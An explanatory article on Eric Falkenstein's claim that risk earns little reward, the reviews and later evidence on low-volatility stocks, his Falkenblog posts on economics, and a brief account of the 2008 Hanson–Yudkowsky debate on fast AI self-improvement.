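Falkenstein does find a reward for taking risk among the safest assets. Investors have earned more by moving from Treasury bills to three-year Treasuries, or from the safest corporate bonds to slightly less safe ones. He attributes most of this reward to people accepting a low return on cash-like assets, which they can spend at any time. Treasury returns fit that explanation. In his data from 1958 to 2010, moving from 5-year to 10-year bonds added only about 0.2 percentage points a year, and moving from 10-year to 20-year bonds added 0.09, although volatility kept rising.

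Stocks are a bigger problem for him, because in the usual data they have beaten safe assets by a wide margin. He argues that investors didn't receive most of that difference, and subtracts:

- 2 points for the gap between average and compounded returns
- 3 for the luck of the American market, since investors in countries such as Russia and China lost everything
- 3 for taxes
- 3 for investors' habit of buying after prices have risen
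- 2 for trading costs

Falkenstein's adjustments total 13 points, while finance professors in surveys assumed a premium of 5 to 6%. He says a critic could reject half the adjustments and the premium would still be no more than zero.

Bayesian Investor's *Finding Alpha* (2009), a mostly favourable review, says that adding up the adjustments is "clearly wrong", because the one for taxes assumes some of the others don't apply. The book's total was even higher, at 15 points. The adjustments for bad timing and trading costs also reflect how people invest, and a patient owner of an index fund avoids most of both. Falkenstein acknowledges that the professors had probably already allowed for American luck. Before tax, only the 2-point adjustment for compounding remains, which leaves a premium of 3 to 4%.

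Taxes can remove much of the remaining premium for some people. Falkenstein cites an estimate that an American in the top tax bracket kept 6.72% a year from the S&P 500 between 1961 and 2005, while tax-free municipal bonds paid 6.14%. A premium near zero is therefore believable for a heavily taxed investor who trades often, but Falkenstein hasn't shown that it is near zero for everyone.

The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks the premium is positive. In the Marginal Revolution post *Eric Falkenstein's Finding Alpha*, he suggests that people hate to think of themselves as losers, and that their spouses may criticise an investment for years after it falls. Investors would want a reward for putting up with this. Cowen's explanation relies on social pressure, as Falkenstein's does, but leads to the opposite conclusion.

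### Rival explanations and the reviews

Cowen liked the book and the idea of status-seeking, but saw no clear test that would distinguish that idea from other theories, many of which can also explain why beta hardly matters for stock returns.

One explanation is limits on borrowing. In the CAPM, an investor who wants a beta of 1.5 can borrow an amount equal to half their own money and put it all in the market. Many funds can't borrow, so they buy high-beta stocks instead. This extra demand lowers the returns on those stocks, even if the market as a whole still pays a premium.

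In *Betting Against Correlation* (2017), Cliff Asness and three co-authors tried to separate the effect of borrowing limits from the taste for lottery-like stocks. According to Alpha Architect's summary, they first compared stocks with similar volatility but different correlations with the market, since borrowing limits should matter for beta and not for volatility. They then looked for stocks whose highest recent daily returns were unusually large relative to their volatility, which should attract gamblers. Low-correlation stocks did well after adjusting for beta, and the lottery-like ones did badly, so the results support both explanations. Falkenstein already uses lottery-seeking to explain negative risk premiums. The evidence for borrowing limits is a bigger problem for his theory, because they can produce a flat relation between beta and return without any envy.

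He later surveyed these theories with David Blitz and Pim van Vliet of Robeco, an asset manager that runs low-volatility funds. In *A Survey of Low Volatility Theories* (2013), Falkenstein says they didn't set out to champion any one of them. *Why is there a volatility effect?* (2014), Robeco's summary of the paper, counts more than ten explanations and says it is too soon to discard the CAPM entirely, a much milder position than the one in Falkenstein's books.

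Other reviewers mostly complained about the writing. Aleph Blog agreed with much of *Finding Alpha* but said it needed a better editor and wasn't worth $95, since Falkenstein's blog covered much of it for free. Elfenbein (2012) found the argument of *The Missing Risk Premium* strong but its editing "somewhat sloppy". Kirkus Reviews thought the same book might be too technical for ordinary readers but eye-opening for specialists. Value and Opportunity's *Book review* praised the summary of the evidence but called it common knowledge among value investors, who look for cheap shares and ignore volatility.

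The warmest review, Canadian Financial DIY's *Book Review* (2013), gave the second book five stars despite its dense sentences and missing index. The reviewer, who had bought a low-volatility fund, reported that Falkenstein expected the data to convince doubters by about 2050.

### Has the anomaly lasted?

The S&P 500 Low Volatility Index holds the 100 least volatile stocks in the S&P 500. Valantasis reports in *S&P 500 Low Volatility Index* that it returned 10.45% a year in the 15 years after its launch in April 2011, while the full S&P 500 returned 13.24%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown to about $44,000 in the low-volatility stocks and $65,000 in the S&P 500. The gap since 1989 is much smaller, at 9.92% a year against 10.56%, and the low-volatility stocks earned more return per unit of volatility. The figures before 2011 are a reconstruction, because the index didn't exist yet.

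These results are worse for Falkenstein's theory than for the low-volatility anomaly. If the safe rate averaged 2%, low-volatility stocks have earned about 75% of the market's premium since 2011, so they would still have beaten the CAPM's prediction if their beta was below 0.75. But Falkenstein claims that risk generally earns nothing extra, and investors who took more risk over those 15 years earned considerably more. A long rising market would favour riskier stocks under almost any theory, so this period alone can't settle the question.

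Asset managers have been more positive. Leote de Carvalho, Andreis and Laplenie (2025), in *The Case for Low-Risk Equity Investing*, found that the anomaly persisted from 2011 to 2025. They work for BNP Paribas Asset Management, which sells low-risk funds. Baltussen, Blitz and van Vliet argued in *The Volatility Effect Revisited* (2020) that there was little sign of investors trading the anomaly away, because many were neutral or took the opposite position.

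Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published anomalies, each as a portfolio that buys the favoured stocks and bets against the others. Up to 2005, the median portfolio earned 0.48% a month across all stocks. After 2005, excluding the smallest companies, it earned 0.07%, before trading costs. The result covers anomalies as a group and doesn't single out low volatility, but it is a reason for caution because it shows how often such patterns fade.

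Another objection is that the strong returns of low-volatility stocks may come from other known patterns. These stocks are often cheap or issued by profitable companies, and both kinds of stock have tended to do well. Larry Swedroe, who writes about investment research, cites evidence in *The Volatility Inversion* (2026) that low-volatility stocks beat the market by 2.0 percentage points a year when they were cheap and lagged it by 1.4 when they were expensive. He therefore left low volatility out of the strategies he recommends.

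*Factoring in the Low-Volatility Factor* (2026), by Amar Soebhag, Guido Baltussen and Pim van Vliet, offers a partial answer. An earlier version used American stocks from 1970 to 2023, according to LeCompte's *A Low-volatility Factor for Standard Models of Stock Returns?* The standard test supports the sceptics, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *The Low-Volatility Factor Finally Gets Its Due*, because adding low volatility to existing models improves the best return per unit of risk by only 0.57%. The researchers then separated buying calm stocks from betting against volatile ones. After removing the effect of the market, the calm stocks earned 3.18% a year, or 2.70% after costs, and adding them alone improved the models by 11.9% on average.

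That supports Falkenstein's practical advice to own low-volatility stocks, though the researchers' employers include Erasmus University and Robeco, and Robeco has an interest in the answer. Betting against volatile stocks earned less, 1.83% a year before costs, and for most strategies in the study these bets lost money after costs.

The strategy also has very bad spells. Swedroe reports that a low-volatility portfolio tracked by the investment firm Verdad fell about 13% from late March to mid-June 2026, as investors rushed into speculative stocks. Verdad found few worse two-month stretches since 1996. Low-volatility stocks recovered by 8 to 10% within six months after three earlier falls of more than 10%, in 2000 and 2001, but kept losing after four others between 2002 and 2020.

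## What was Falkenblog, and what did he say there about futurism and AI?

Falkenblog is Falkenstein's personal blog on finance, economics and politics. Alpha Architect dates its articles from 2008, and reposted his history of low-volatility investing in January 2015. Falkenstein says on the blog that he wrote it to champion his "pet ideas", usually about low-volatility investing or libertarian politics, and that it helped him clarify his thoughts. By his own account, the Wall Street Journal named it one of the best economics blogs in 2010, near the height of his blogging. Abnormal Returns, a finance blog, interviewed him and called his research controversial because it contradicts much of the standard literature.

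In December 2009 he posted about every other day, sometimes twice in a day. Many posts argued that risk earns no reward, but he also reviewed films, wrote about mixed martial arts and criticised financial regulators. He regularly criticised Paul Krugman, the economist and New York Times columnist, as well as government stimulus spending and university diversity programmes.

By September 2013 he was posting about once a week, and on the 24th he posted an entry titled "Bye", his last that year. He posted the history of low-volatility investing later. He now writes about blogging in the past tense, and says that "5 or so years of that is enough." He has also become a Christian, which he considers more profound than his libertarianism.

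### A quarrel with economics

A typical post takes something Falkenstein has just read or heard and argues that the author has missed a simpler explanation. In October 2010, for example, he disputed the finance economist John Campbell's explanation of why investors would buy Treasury bonds paying about 2.5% when they expected inflation of about 3%. Campbell argued that the bonds work like insurance because they do well in a recession. In *Low Volatility Conference* and other posts from the same week, Falkenstein (2010) wrote that he thought yields were low because the Federal Reserve was buying hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds with money it had created. He called the result a bubble and expected inflation to follow. He gave no date, but American consumer prices rose by less than 2% a year on average over the next decade, and high inflation arrived only in 2021.

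He could be just as hard on popular writers. In a post that survives in part in Isegoria's *Gary Gorton vs. Michael Lewis* (2010), he compared the two men's books on the financial crisis. He found Gorton's insightful but dry. When Lewis expressed shock that banks bet against products they were selling, Falkenstein replied that every market needs sellers and that the departments of a large bank disagree with one another, as voters do about taxes.

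His most sweeping complaint was about macroeconomics. Nobel laureate Edmund Phelps had said in a podcast that the field had learned a lot in the past generation, partly by disproving some of its theories. One of these was the Phillips curve, the idea that a government can lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Falkenstein disagreed in a post that Isegoria excerpted on 1 March 2010. He thought that becoming enthusiastic about a bad idea and then refuting it was "hardly progress". He also thought the field's newer mathematical methods mostly let economists show that various things could be true.

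His main example was the multiplier, the change in total output for each extra dollar the government spends. He put Robert Barro's estimate at −1.1 and Joseph Stiglitz's at about 2. On $100 billion of spending, these two respected economists would differ by $310 billion and disagree about whether output would rise or fall. The Barro figure looks like a mistake, because his 2009 estimates for defence spending were between 0 and 1, and −1.1 matches his estimate for taxes. But the difference between a multiplier below 1 and one of 2 is still large enough to determine whether a stimulus is worth its cost.

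Falkenstein concluded that macroeconomists had learned only that Soviet-style socialism doesn't produce faster growth, and that they had learned it from the Soviet Union's failure, not from theory. Phelps had a stronger case than Falkenstein allowed, because a central bank that no longer accepts higher inflation to raise employment avoids a damaging mistake, even if economists had earlier encouraged it.

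Three years later he returned to the subject in "Economath and the Drake Equation" (25 August 2013). The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we might be able to contact. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction that have planets, the number of planets suitable for life, and so on. Falkenstein (2013) objected that nobody knows most of these numbers. If three of them could each be anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the answer can vary by a factor of a million. "An expression that can imply anything implies nothing," he wrote, though he thought the equation was worth writing down.

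He thought many economic models had the same weakness, and that even precise ones could be useless. His example of a precise one was the Baumol–Tobin model of how much cash people hold:

M = √(CY / 2i)

M is the average amount of cash held, C is the cost of each withdrawal, Y is yearly income and i is the interest rate forgone by holding cash. If a withdrawal costs $2, income is $40,000 and the interest rate is 4%, a person should hold $1,000 on average. At 16% they should hold $500, because holding cash means giving up more interest. Falkenstein used to teach this model and admired how neatly it follows from its assumptions, but he said it doesn't fit the data. He didn't think dropping mathematics altogether was the answer, since sociology uses less of it and he considered that field no better.

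### What referees reward

Falkenstein blamed the journals for some of this. In "Peer Review All About Politics" (7 December 2009), he responded to people who cited peer review as proof that climate science was objective. He took up the blogger Shannon Love's argument that anonymous referees mainly protect editors, who can reject a paper without making an enemy. He added that he had refereed many papers and had never tried to reproduce a result from the authors' data, so he wouldn't have caught a subtle fraud.

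Referees also judge whether a paper is useful, which Falkenstein said means guessing what other researchers will want to cite. That favours fashionable methods. He listed several that economists had once considered exemplary, including very large models of the whole economy. He thought that nobody had refuted them, and that they fell out of favour as the professors who had built careers on them retired.

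Four days earlier, in "Science in Practice", he had shared a story from David Hakes, an economics professor. Referees had rejected a paper by Hakes and a co-author because its results were self-evident. The co-author then rewrote it in a more general form, with fifteen equations, two proofs and an appendix with nineteen more equations. Hakes could no longer understand the paper, but the first journal they tried accepted it.

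This is one anecdote, and Falkenstein had a personal interest in it. Later that month he wrote that a referee had called his model of envy too simple. He could have satisfied such critics with a general model that covered both the standard theory and his, but he considered that "disingenuous, pretentious, and ambiguous." He passed over the fact that researchers can use a general model to estimate from data how much people care about relative wealth, whereas his model assumes the answer.

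### Can people be too clever?

In "Innovation Is Not Rewarded", which Isegoria excerpted on 10 November 2009, Falkenstein argued that very intelligent people are drawn to unconventional ideas, most of which are wrong. A quick mind is an advantage at school, where someone else supplies the questions, but he thought the cleverest people tend to choose odd questions that lead nowhere once they have to find their own. He had seen this in finance, where he said there were hundreds of worthless, "insanely convoluted" in-house models for every one that became a standard tool.

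Falkenstein concluded that the best IQ to have is about 125, not 180, and suggested that 125 is probably the most common IQ among presidents and chief executives. Even if it is, that doesn't prove his point. On the usual scale, about one person in 20 scores 125 or more, but only about one in 20 million scores 180, so most leaders would be nearer 125 even if every extra point helped. He also drew on people he had met at Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, but its members may not be typical of clever people.

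His narrower claim, that innovation tends to be bad "for the innovator", is easier to defend because it can be true even when the few successes benefit everyone else. His own career with low-volatility investing is a fair example.

He made a similar argument in his obituary of Paul Samuelson, the economist who did the most to make economics mathematical. Falkenstein thought Samuelson was honest and probably immeasurably brilliant, but wrong about the largest questions. The 1989 edition of Samuelson's textbook, written with William Nordhaus, still cited the Soviet economy as proof that central planning could thrive. Falkenstein concluded that getting the right answer depends heavily on a person's starting assumptions. He compared raw intelligence to a giant computer with internet access, which wouldn't make a randomly chosen person productive.

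This is hard to reconcile with the end of his 2013 post on mathematics, where he wrote that "there is no method but to be very intelligent".

### The foom debate

Some of Falkenstein's readers also followed Overcoming Bias, a blog about mistakes in human reasoning. Its main writers before 2009 were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*. In 2008 they used the blog to argue about foom, a very fast rise in an AI system's abilities as it improves itself. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critic of the idea describes it as a jump from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

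Yudkowsky thought this was possible because an AI system that improves its own design also gets better at making the next improvement. Suppose a system takes a year to double its ability. If each doubling halves the time needed for the next, the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and all of them fit within two years. But if each doubling is also twice as hard to find as the last, the extra ability only cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling still takes a year. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate innovations spread across the economy, so that no single project would get far ahead of everyone else. He did think growth could become extremely fast, particularly if people learned to run copies of human brains on computers, so the two disagreed largely about whether one system could get far ahead on its own. The collected exchange also includes chapters by Carl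 Shulman and James Miller.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about evidence. In *Distrusting Drama*, Hanson was suspicious of new abstract theories with dramatic implications when their inventors hadn't yet convinced experts that the theories helped with more ordinary cases. Yudkowsky complained, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again*, that people on each side pick whichever comparison suits them, and the argument turns into "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky later claimed that, judging by how history went, he had done better than Hanson.

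### Falkenstein on AI and the future

Little is documented about Falkenstein's views on AI. He mentioned Hanson more than once, but on other subjects. In December 2009 he defended Hanson's post about sex and bargaining in marriage, and in 2013 he listed Hanson among the bloggers who thought economics relied too much on mathematics. He didn't discuss foom in his posts from late 2009, late October 2010 or the late summer of 2013. He may have written about it at other times, but he has no known forecast about AI that could be checked against later events. He also doesn't mention AI in the account of his career on Falkenblog, which he has updated to include his Ethereum contracts.

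In November 2009 a commenter at Econlib (2009) was discussing Robin Hanson's interest in uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). The commenter recommended Falkenstein's post "Innovation Is Not Rewarded" and suggested that being held back by creative but wrong ideas might be "Robin's problem." Falkenstein hadn't applied the argument to Hanson in that post. It would be weak evidence against uploading, because even if most unusual ideas fail, that doesn't show what is wrong with this one.

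Falkenstein wrote about the future mostly in passing. The most substantial example is his post of 30 November 2009 on the economist Paul Romer, who had tried to explain why some countries keep getting richer. In Romer's model, a company's output depends on its own labour and capital and also on the total capital in the economy, which stands for shared knowledge. When everyone invests more, everyone becomes more productive, so a country can settle into either high or low growth.

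Falkenstein objected that if productivity gains led to further gains, growth in rich countries should have sped up over the past century, and it hadn't. He also thought the model couldn't explain why the United States ended up with high growth and Haiti didn't. Like Hanson and Yudkowsky, he was arguing about feedback, but he wrote about national economies and didn't extend the argument to machines.

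He was ruder about Romer's enthusiasm for rearranging matter. Romer had pointed out that a cow is a self-repairing machine made of common atoms. Falkenstein joked that if people could only arrange atoms into cow-like things, "robot maids, jetpacks, and holodecks" would arrive, and he compared the idea to a comic book reader's fantasies. Romer could fairly reply that the cow only shows how much is possible with ordinary materials. Falkenstein objected that knowing this doesn't help anyone build such machines, but he wasn't predicting that robot maids would never exist.

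He was not always gloomy about technology, either. In October 2010 he approvingly quoted the writer Matt Ridley's remark that no nonrenewable resource has ever run out, because people move on to something else first.

He was more consistently sceptical of people who become famous for one correct prediction. That same month he discussed Todd Combs, an investment manager Warren Buffett had just hired, who had done well by betting against banks before the financial crisis. Falkenstein thought that someone who predicts a very unlikely event is probably "a lucky crank, not a genius". To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1 forecaster in 100 is skilled and has a 50% chance of predicting a crisis, while 5% of the others predict one anyway, then only about 9% of those who turn out to be right are skilled. This is a good reason not to trust a forecaster because of one success, but it is little help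 in judging the merits of the next forecast.

Of Falkenstein's known remarks, the closest to the worry about superhuman AI is a joke about aliens in his 21 December 2009 review of the film *Avatar*. He wrote that when species from different ecosystems meet, one usually has 100 times the brainpower of the other. He said he would bet on whichever side had crossed light years to get there, and he didn't expect the visitors to treat humans well.
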